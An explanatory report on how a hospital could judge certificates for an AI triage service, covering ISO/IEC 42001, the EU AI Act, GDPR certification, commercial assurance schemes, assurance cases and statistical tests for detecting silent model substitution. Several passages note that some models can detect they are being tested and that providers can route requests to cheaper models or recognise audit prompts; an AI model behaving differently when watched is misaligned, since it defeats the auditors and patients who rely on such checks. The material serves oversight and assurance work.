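The hospital can reasonably believe, based on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, that the provider has rules for managing its AI work and that an auditor found it following them. The auditor relies on policies, records and interviews. The certificate is useful because, if the service puts a patient with sepsis at the bottom of the list, someone at the provider should have the job of finding out why.

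What else the certificate covers depends on the company. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls. Each company decides which apply and gives its reasons for excluding the rest in a statement of applicability. Two certified companies may have adopted quite different controls, so the hospital should ask for this statement too.

The British Standards Institution (2026) compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out the quality management that providers of high-risk systems need. Article 17 requires design, verification and validation for each AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the process and lets the company choose the controls, and it does not cover a strategy for complying with the Act. The Institution sells standards and audits, so it gains if companies decide they need another standard, but anyone can check its comparison against the two texts.

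ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, gives readers more confidence in the audit but does not expand what the audit covers. Quinn's *UK Sets Global Benchmark With New ISO For AI Auditors* reports that the British Standards Institution says the standard is needed for consistent assessment. CDP Institute's *Global AI Audit Standard Emerges from UK* notes that the standard sets criteria for certification and does not address AI products themselves.

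An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor never has to explain a particular ranking, so the model's opacity is hardly a problem, and the patients' notes can stay where they are. The certificate can therefore be obtained for almost any model, which is also why Kuch and Kirmes's "trust anchor" shows so little about this model.

### Two routes under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems two ways to show conformity. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and puts the CE marking on the product. Under the other procedure, a notified body audits the quality management, examines the documentation and issues a certificate.

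For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, the provider's own declaration is enough. The exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition. A provider of a biometric system may still choose this route, called internal control, if it has fully applied harmonised standards, the European standards that turn the Act's requirements into technical specifications. Emergency triage is a listed use that is not biometric, so under the AI Act alone, the CE marking on the triage service would rest on the provider's declaration and would not be a certificate in ISO/IEC's vocabulary.

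In practice the service would probably also count as a medical device, and medical device law usually requires a notified body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. That body would check the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. Those requirements may still change, because the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 provides for the Commission to limit individual requirements where the law on a product already protects people equally well.

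An opaque model can meet most of the Act's requirements. Article 13 requires that users be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider declares in the instructions for use. The Act sets no accuracy figure for triage, and a provider can meet both articles without knowing why the model ranks one patient above another. As for sensitive information, a notified body can see the training data where necessary, but the model's parameters only as a last resort.

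The hospital can infer from a provider's declaration that the provider has accepted legal responsibility for its claim. If a notified body has issued a certificate, the hospital can also infer that this independent body found the documentation adequate and could have demanded more tests. The hospital should not assume that the body ran any tests itself.

### How far the EU system has got

None of this is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The European Union says the changes were needed partly because standards were late and member states were slow to set up assessment arrangements.

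By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management. The British Standards Institution's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition on 23 July and promised a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the law. That presumption applies only once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, and the Institution's slides from 21 July listed EN 18286 as not yet cited.

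Even if EN 18286 were cited, most of the hospital's questions would stay open. The standard follows Article 17, so it covers how the provider runs its work. A triage provider that applied it perfectly would gain no presumption of conformity for its model's accuracy, robustness or training data. The first standard to appear is therefore another one about the organisation, and the measurands that Kuch and Kirmes described as missing are still not available.

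Assessors have been preparing anyway. In March 2026 the German company DEKRA announced it was the first organisation authorised to assess biometric systems under the Act, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. On 24 March the British Standards Institution (2026) announced temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. An accreditation body can judge an assessor's staff and procedures, but in March it had no harmonised standard for the accuracy of such systems to judge the assessor's tests against.

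Others sell voluntary certificates in the meantime. TÜV SÜD (2025), one of Germany's technical inspection companies, offers one confirming that a product meets "some or all" of the general technical requirements. The logo alone does not show whether accuracy was among them. The TÜV companies will start a joint AI certification programme in 2027, with three kinds of assessment. *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) names the pilot participants as the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege. The companies plan to use the pilots to settle the final criteria. Their association, TÜV-Verband, which represents the sellers of the certificates, calls the pilot phase a success in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*.

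The German Federal Office for Information Security is drafting a public alternative, an audit framework for providers and operators of AI systems. *A5* (2026), by the security consultancy usd, describes the draft, on which the office took comments until 31 August 2026.

### Data protection certificates

The GDPR also provides for certificates. Under Article 42, they cover processing operations, such as collecting, ranking and storing patients' notes. A data protection authority or the EDPB approves the criteria, and an accredited certifier applies them. In October 2022 the EDPB approved Europrivacy, the first set of criteria for use across the EU.

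Under the GDPR, an organisation that applies for a certificate must give the certifier all the information and access to its processing that the procedure requires. The GDPR does not require the certifier to exhaust other means first, so a certifier who needed to examine a model for memorised notes would have a stronger claim to access than a notified body under the AI Act.

A data protection certificate gives the hospital reason to believe that an independent body checked matters such as the legal basis for using the notes, who can open them and when the provider deletes them. The hospital and the provider each remain liable for their own part despite the certificate. It is harder to establish whether the model itself leaks, because the certifier would have to apply the EDPB's test of "insignificant" likelihood, and nobody has set a number for it. Opacity matters here mainly because people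 have a right to meaningful information about some automated decisions. A service could handle every note lawfully and still send the wrong patient home, because the accuracy of the ranking is at most a side issue in this kind of certification.

### The British Standards Institution's schemes

In October 2026 the British Standards Institution launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language-model performance and product risk management, as Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The biometric scheme is the AI Act assessment for which the institution obtained its accreditation.

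The language-model scheme comes closest to what the hospital wants. The British Standards Institution's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* offers independent tests of a model that a company has adapted for its own use, which is what the triage provider has. The testers judge outputs "against defined, measurable criteria", so they don't need an explanation of the model. The public description gives no metrics or pass marks, so two providers could advertise the assessment after different tests. The hospital would have to ask each for its criteria and results.

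An older British Standards Institution service for AI systems in general verifies that a system meets the manufacturer's own claims about performance, bias and robustness, using metrics from international standards. The manufacturer therefore chooses the criteria. Suppose the triage provider claims that its service agreed with senior doctors on 95% of adult patients' notes at two hospitals. The assessor can confirm this, and the confirmation will be useful. But if the provider knows that its service does badly with patients who need an interpreter, it can make no claim about them.

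The vocabulary is also confusing. According to a leaflet from the British Standards Institution (2025), this service ends in a "Confirmation Letter". The Institution's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists the same service under "Get Certified" but the language-model scheme under "Assessment". Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* calls the result a certification. It reports that the review of Corsight's facial recognition included tests on controlled data, tests with degraded data, checks for bias and a look at governance. A police force can infer from this that an outsider checked the company's figures, but not that those figures are good enough for arresting people.

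In the third scheme, described in the British Standards Institution's *AI Risk Management Assessment*, an assessor examines how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one product, following NIST's risk management framework and ISO/IEC 23894. The scope is narrower than that of ISO/IEC 42001, which helps the hospital because it learns about the triage service rather than the provider's work in general. But the evidence is still about how the company manages risk, so an assessor could finish without measuring how many urgent cases the service misses.

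### The AICPA and AIUC certificate

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint certificate for AI systems and agents in October 2026. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of such systems. Business risk is the risk to a company, which partly overlaps with the risk to patients.

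The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains that the certificate combines two existing schemes. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, matters such as confidentiality and privacy. Like an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, it can show who has access to the training notes. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, and assessors test the agent itself.

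Most public descriptions of AIUC-1 come from interested parties. Fieldguide (2026), whose agents hold the certificate, says the standard covers data protection, operational boundaries, resistance to attack and error prevention. Schellman, the first authorised auditor, says it is based on technical testing of a product's guardrails and recommends using it alongside ISO/IEC 42001, which Schellman also audits. AIUC arranges insurance for AI agents, which gives it a financial reason to want tests that predict failures, but it also benefits when more companies get the certificate.

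A certificate can cover a single AI agent. According to CFO Dive, the accounting firm KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's professionals by voice and summarises what they know. Someone who heard that "KPMG's AI is certified" would probably think the certificate covered much more. A KPMG representative called the certificate "evidence of rigor" that does not eliminate risks. KPMG announced at the same time that it would join the consortium that helps shape the standard. Experienced users can improve a standard, but the hospital may want to know how many of the people who write it also need to pass it.

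AIUC's co-founder says the KPMG agent went through independent adversarial testing, in which testers try to make an agent break its rules. For an agent that books the hospital's beds, such a test is more relevant to leaks than any audit of access controls. Here too, failed attacks are only limited evidence that an agent is secure, and some models can detect that they are being tested. The agent may also rank patients badly even if it resists every attack.

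The schemes differ in what they cover as follows.

| Scheme | Object | Evidence | Does an outsider test behaviour? | Opacity and sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Policies, records, interviews | No | Auditor needs no explanation of the model; data can stay with the provider |
| AI Act, provider's declaration | One system | Provider's own documentation and tests | No | Users must be able to interpret outputs; no outside access before sale |
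| AI Act, notified body | One system and the provider's quality management | Documentation, and data where necessary | Only if the provider's tests fall short | Same duty to users; parameters only as a last resort |
| GDPR certificate | Processing of personal data | Whatever information and access the certifier needs | Not for accuracy | Personal data are the main subject; opacity matters for people's rights |
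| British Standards Institution, performance | Adapted model, or a maker's claims | Test results | Yes | Tests of outputs need no explanation |
| British Standards Institution, risk management | Handling of one product's risks | Comparison with NIST and ISO/IEC frameworks | Not its main purpose | Depends on the product's risks |
| AICPA and AIUC | Company's controls and its AI systems or agents | Accountant's report, audit, technical tests | Yes, largely of safeguards | Tests of outputs need no explanation; data protection is a main subject |

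### An attempt to certify an art installation

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tested how far an assessor could get in certifying a real system. They chose RIOT, an art installation that shows a film about a riot, photographs the viewer's face and changes the story according to the emotion it detects. Its emotion-detection software, EmoPy, is open source and uses a network with only about 15,600 parameters, so neither secrecy nor size should have been much of an obstacle.

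The Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue is a long public questionnaire from a German research organisation. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor describes the system, rates how much harm a failure in each dimension could cause, and then answers detailed questions on the dimensions where the harm could be significant.

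The researchers examined only reliability and fairness, to keep the work manageable. They had rated transparency as low-risk, because a viewer loses little if nobody can explain why the film took a certain turn. They had rated data protection as medium-risk, because the installation records faces, but still left it out. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence of how well the catalogue works for opaque models or sensitive data.

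Even so, the system failed. It performed well enough for its purpose, but the documentation was incomplete and nobody had tested its robustness properly. Fairness could not be certified because no one had defined which groups to compare or by what measure. The trained model in the installation was not public, so the researchers had to assume that it was EmoPy's standard network with four emotions (anger, fear, calm and surprise). They may therefore have assessed a different model from the one in the installation. The development team had moved on years before. Its former lead answered questions, but no one could fill the gaps in the documentation or fix the faults.

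The questionnaire covers documents and never code directly, so the researchers think it is nearly unusable for a project that consists only of code. They see a possible advantage for proprietary systems, since documentation alone might be enough for a certificate. That would suit the triage provider but would be a drawback for the hospital, because a provider could pass by describing a secret model well.

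### Rebuilding the system to pass

In Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the same team rebuilt the emotion recogniser, improved it and assessed it again. Their reconstruction of the old model was right 53.9% of the time on four emotions. Tests then showed that it gave its answers a probability of only about 27%, when a uniform guess would give 25%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities $p_i$ over the possible answers, was 1.38. With four answers, the highest possible value is

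$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln p_i=\ln 4\approx 1.386$$

The accuracy figures in the documents did not show this, and the researchers conclude that testing can reveal problems that a document review misses. That conclusion is sound, but the example supports it less than it appears to. The reconstruction had about 1,700 parameters and the original had 15,600, so the fault may not have existed in the installation. Low confidence also doesn't mean that a network is unreliable. A developer can raise a network's confidence without changing any of its answers by multiplying its scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities.

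The improved model had over 300,000 parameters and was trained on more images. Its accuracy rose to 68.2%, above the 60% minimum, and its confidence rose to 78.7%, which the researchers count as a success. But if 78.7% is the average over all its answers, the model is now overconfident by about ten percentage points. A triage service that passes uncertain cases to a nurse would be safer with an underconfident model than an overconfident one.

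To assess fairness, the team needed people's sex, race and age, which the original images did not record, so they used another program, FairFace, to estimate these from the faces. The result therefore also depends on the errors of this second learned model. Accuracy differed by 3.6 percentage points between women and men, and by 7.9 between the racial groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. The researchers judged both gaps acceptable. Accuracy was 45.6% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers could not find more training images of older people, and they point out that older people are not the installation's main audience.

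The researchers still judged that the model met the catalogue's fairness criteria. That is defensible for an art installation, and they write that other uses would require a solution first. The result therefore depends heavily on the scope of the assessment. If a product for care homes carried the words "meets the fairness criteria", quoted accurately from this assessment, readers would be badly misled.

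Data protection and autonomy again went unexamined, here because the researchers lacked time. They also state that they assessed their own work and that the result does not show conformity with the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard or a legal assessment procedure. The assessment mainly benefited the developers, who had to look for missing data and weak results while they could still change the model.

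Researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the certification company CertX went further towards testing, with a scheme that pairs each requirement with technical methods and metrics. Carmen Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues described it in a 2025 publication. The pairing addresses the complaint that the Fraunhofer catalogue gives little guidance on how to answer its questions. The scheme covers areas including reliability, transparency, safety and security, and human oversight, and the team tried the methods on real applications. However, choosing a metric does not determine what score is good enough, and a transparency metric for an opaque model has the weaknesses of the explanation tool behind it.

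### Outside assessment in US law

American law has no general counterpart to the notified body. New York City's hiring law requires a yearly outside audit, but only of selection rates. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its fuller duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, report the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

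A developer could apparently comply with California's law by reporting that no outsider took part. The law is stricter about trade secrets, which developers may black out only if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A hospital could usefully ask for the same from a triage provider that sends it a shortened test report. The law would not help the hospital much, because a model that misranks patients is far from what California counts as catastrophic.

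Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. An assessment like the British Standards Institution's, which uses a NIST framework, could help the company show that it complies. The defence does not depend on holding a certificate, so a court would still have to decide whether the company complied.

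SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the developer could use the certificate in its defence. This would attract far more developers than a voluntary logo does, and the certifiers could update their requirements faster than a legislature could. But developers would be paying certifiers for protection in court, which would give them an incentive to choose the most lenient one. Patients harmed by a certified model might find it harder to win compensation, even if the certifier had never tested the model on anyone like them.

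## How can partial evidence support a certificate, and when does the certificate lapse?

No certificate on sale in late 2026 covers all four of the hospital's concerns. An assessor may still have good evidence about parts of them, such as a clean test, a rule that overrides the model and a privacy guarantee for the training notes. Someone then has to argue from this evidence to a conclusion about the service. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power set out such arguments in an assurance case, also called a safety case if the claim is about safety.

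### An assurance case for the triage service

An assurance case divides a main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. It also states the assumptions that link the evidence to each claim, and the doubts that would defeat the argument. Some doubts concern the claim itself. For example, if the service ranks a patient with sepsis last, that is evidence that it misses urgent cases. Other doubts concern only the evidence. If the doctors who scored the test had already seen the service's rankings, the miss rate might still be low, but the test would no longer show that.

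For the hospital, the main claim might be that, for one year, the March version of the service is safe enough to recommend the order in which doctors see adult patients, as long as nurses can overrule it. An assessor could support this with four smaller claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main assumptions | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service ranks fewer than 0.1% of urgent adults too low | No misses among 3,000 urgent patients in a silent trial (95% confidence) | Next year's notes resemble those in the trial; the doctors would have noticed a miss | Nurses write differently once they rely on the service |
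| Everyone with a recorded blood oxygen below 90% is in the top group | The assessor read the rule and all the code that runs after it | Nurses enter the reading in the right field | An update that re-sorts the list after the rule |
| The model reveals very little about whether a patient's notes were in the training data (ε = 1) | The assessor checked the training program and the calculation | The limit covers all of a patient's notes | A second model trained on the same notes |
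| The hospital will notice if the service gets worse | A duty to review, every week, low-ranked patients who reached intensive care within a day | Someone does the review and can switch the service off | Staff skip the reviews in a busy winter |

The step from these four claims to the main one rests on judgement. A miss rate of 0.1% would mean about seven missed patients a year at this hospital, and no test can determine whether that is safe enough. It depends partly on how many urgent patients the nurses miss without the service, which somebody should measure. The assessor also has to judge whether the four claims are enough. None of them concerns fair treatment, so a certifier who accepted the main claim would be deciding that the hospital can do without evidence of it. Because the case is written down, the hospital can at least see this gap and object.

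### Evidence that shares an assumption

An assessor might hope to make up for weak evidence by collecting more of it. This works only if the different checks can fail independently. Suppose a check lets a bad service pass with probability $b$ when its assumptions hold. If $k$ checks are independent, a bad service passes all of them with probability $b^k$. But suppose they all rely on one assumption, which is false with probability $q$, and that every check then passes whatever the service is like. The probability becomes

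$$q+(1-q)\,b^k$$

With $b$ and $q$ both at 5%, one check lets a bad service through 9.8% of the time. Two checks let it through 5.2% of the time, and further checks cannot bring the figure below 5%. An assessor who treated the two checks as independent would have calculated about 1%.

In triage, the silent trial and a separate test with reworded notes might both use the same doctors' judgement of who is urgent. If these doctors underestimate how urgent headaches in pregnancy are, both tests will miss the problem. The weekly review adds more than another test of this kind would, because it relies on who reached intensive care instead of the doctors' judgement.

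Sound evidence about each part of a system may not show that the whole is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat but enables harm as part of an agent that links many tool calls. In triage, the model and the oxygen rule might both work perfectly, but the nurse's screen might show only the first 20 patients.

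Brundage and colleagues describe several ways auditors can mistake a part for the whole. An auditor may examine a company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier internal one, or check a well-protected public service while the servers that store the model are exposed. They conclude that auditors should assess the whole company. That makes sense for the companies they study, which develop the most capable models and run many systems that outsiders never see. The hospital, however, is buying only one service.

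### The risk of confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, because people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

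Defenders of assurance cases accept the danger and propose writing the cases differently. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want authors to record the doubts about each step, including any counter-evidence, and show how they resolved them. This helps, but a provider can fill the list with doubts it has already answered. Others want authors to state how confident they are. That can reveal a weak step, but in 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that proposed methods for calculating confidence in a whole argument can give implausible results. A rating for each step, with reasons, seems more useful to the hospital than a single percentage.

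Independent challenge is the most convincing remedy, because it does not rely on the authors to doubt their own work. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors fix their questions, metrics and pass marks before seeing any results. The company may correct factual errors in the draft, and the final record can include its objections. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it.

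OpenAI now uses safety cases for its own models. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. It described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. By the time OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

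These are a developer's arguments about its own models, so Leveson's criticism applies fully. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to resolve disputes. Independent assessment is a better check on bias than any rule about how to write a safety case, provided that the assessors can challenge the case before OpenAI acts on it.

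### Grading the strength of the evidence

Two certificates with the same wording may rest on very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level means that the auditor can be more confident in the findings, not that the company is safer, so an audit at a high level could establish that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Access | Duration | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
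|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals, safety documents, staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
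| 4, very high | Also hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they considered only the first level achievable immediately. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They think the fourth level might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the US and China, but it appeared infeasible then.

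Even the cheapest level could cost more than a triage provider earns from one hospital. A single level also works poorly when some claims are easier to verify than others. An assessor can be almost certain of the oxygen rule after reading a few lines of code, but might not be able to tell whether the service treats patients fairly even after years of white-box access. The hospital would learn more from a separate grade for each claim.

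Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a cheaper process for AI systems in general. The assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people whom the system affects, and collects the data, code and documents. A table of criteria then helps the assessor rate both the process and the results at each stage of the system's life. The report gives the system one of four grades:

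1. The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
2. The assessor had enough access, and the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. The system follows best practice.

The first grade is a particularly good idea. Without it, a hospital that sees no certificate cannot tell whether the triage provider refused to show its test results or never applied.

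The evidence that the framework works is still thin. The researchers tried it on two systems, a tool that labels business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and interviewed 11 people who had worked on or with them. They also showed the framework to six experts. The trials did reveal problems. The company had pushed for the labelling tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, and had not properly consulted the intended users, so the tool never went into service. One housing worker wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

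However, Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so interviews were their only test of the half of the framework that covers results. They had also used the first system to develop the framework, so that system is a weak test of it. They describe their evidence as exploratory. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance, so a provider may do so only if a customer or the law requires it.

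### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate for an organisation's management system normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a full reassessment before it expires. GDPR certificates last up to three years, and certificates issued by notified bodies under the AI Act will last up to four or five years. These periods suit an organisation's procedures better than its software, because a provider can rewrite a model's instructions in an afternoon.

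Brundage and colleagues propose that the faster something changes, the more often auditors should check it. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine each release or incident when it happens, and monitor the running service's behaviour continuously. They also propose "live certification", in which the certificate lists the conditions it depends on and drops to a lower level, pending review, when one of them changes. They concede that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new assessment.

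An assurance case makes that decision easier, because it shows which evidence each change affects:

- If the provider retrains the model in June, the trial no longer supports the miss rate and someone has to recalculate the privacy limit, but the oxygen rule still holds.
- If the provider changes only the model's instructions, the privacy limit for the training notes survives and the trial result does not.
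- If nurses adopt a new template, the service is exactly the same, but the trial may no longer represent the notes it receives.
- If the service gains a tool for opening patients' past records, the hospital needs evidence about leaks that the original case never contained.

Requiring reassessment after every change could discourage providers from fixing faults. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and their risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Similarly, the AI Act does not require another assessment when a system that continues to learn after sale changes in ways the provider planned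 and documented at the first assessment.

For triage, such a plan might allow retraining every three months if the new version ranks 3,000 new urgent cases without a miss. This hospital sees about 1,800 urgent patients in three months, so the provider would need notes from a second hospital. Repeated testing also weakens the protection. If the provider submitted twelve versions over three years, each with a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one passed would be 46%. The plan could require a larger test each time, or a return to the previous version if the weekly review finds a miss.

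Some faults will be discovered only when they harm someone. EU medical device law gives manufacturers at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, and ten if a patient has died. The AI Act will set the same two limits for most high-risk systems. A certifier can require the provider to send it these reports too, because a single death may be enough to defeat the claim about missed patients. But someone has to connect the harm to the service before it can be reported, and when a patient deteriorates after four hours in a waiting room, staff may blame a busy night instead.

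### Checking that the certified model is still running

A certificate for the March model is of little use if the hospital cannot tell when the provider replaces that model. A signature from protected hardware would prove which model is running, but few services offer one, so researchers have looked for signs of a change in a service's answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates

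$$D=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the trusted copy, $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the service, and $k$ is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. If the two models are the same, answers from the service resemble answers from the trusted copy as much as answers from either source resemble each other, and $D$ is close to zero. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models differed detectably from the version Meta had released.

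*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of well-known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.82% of the time through Google's own service and about 37% of the time through the resellers. Of 24 resold models, 11 failed an identity test. The paper cautions that such a test can support a suspicion but cannot prove which model answered, and that a reseller that passes may not stay consistent. A triage provider that rents its underlying model should therefore tell the assessor where the model comes from.

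Reputable services also change without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 services for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a service would have an 8% chance of staying the same throughout a three-year certificate. Rates differed widely between services, and the 19 OpenAI services showed no change. Two of the providers the researchers contacted replied, but neither would give details.

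Checking a service hourly with this method costs about 14 cents a year and can detect a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large marketplace disclosed the necessary probabilities. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a provider could learn to recognise the test.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for probabilities by using prompts on which two first words are almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, an unchanged model gives each word about half the time, but even a slight change usually breaks the tie, so that only one word appears. Three answers from an unchanged model will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, but the chance of this happening on all of five such prompts is about one in 1,000. Over 23 days,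 the method found eight lasting changes among 53 services. One matched a public notice that the provider had redirected customers to an entirely different model.

Sometimes even the provider doesn't know that the system has changed. The same study cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A duty to report changes would not have helped, because nobody had decided to change anything.

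A dishonest provider could make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies this tactic, along with the use of compressed models and evasion of known tests, and suggests protected hardware as a way to prove which model is running. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that test prompts should look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't recognize them and send them to the real model.

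Honest providers complicate matters too, because they run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate harmless differences from substitution. It scores each answer by how surprising it is to the certified model:

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For each token $t$, $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the certified model gives it, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance $s_t$ would have if that model had chosen the token itself. A different setting shifts all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. If a substitute model was used, individual answers remain surprising after this adjustment, and the method counts those with $z$ above 3.

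With 200 requests, the method falsely flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, one adapted from Gao and colleagues' method, detected nothing in the settings where the researchers compared the methods under the same allowance for honest differences. But the new method also never detected the substitute in one of the 16 settings, where it was an earlier release of the same model. That is worrying for triage, where the most likely substitute is another version of the provider's own model.

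An alarm should prompt an investigation before anyone suspends the certificate, because at the highest false-alarm rate, a monthly test would raise at least one false alarm in 58% of years. The test also requires a copy of the certified model, which the triage provider keeps secret, so the certifier would have to run the test under the provider's access rules. The hospital can run a simpler check itself by keeping a few hundred invented notes, including pairs of patients whom the service ranks almost equally, and mixing some of them into a test account's ordinary traffic each week. If many close pairs switch order, the hospital should ask the provider what it has altered.
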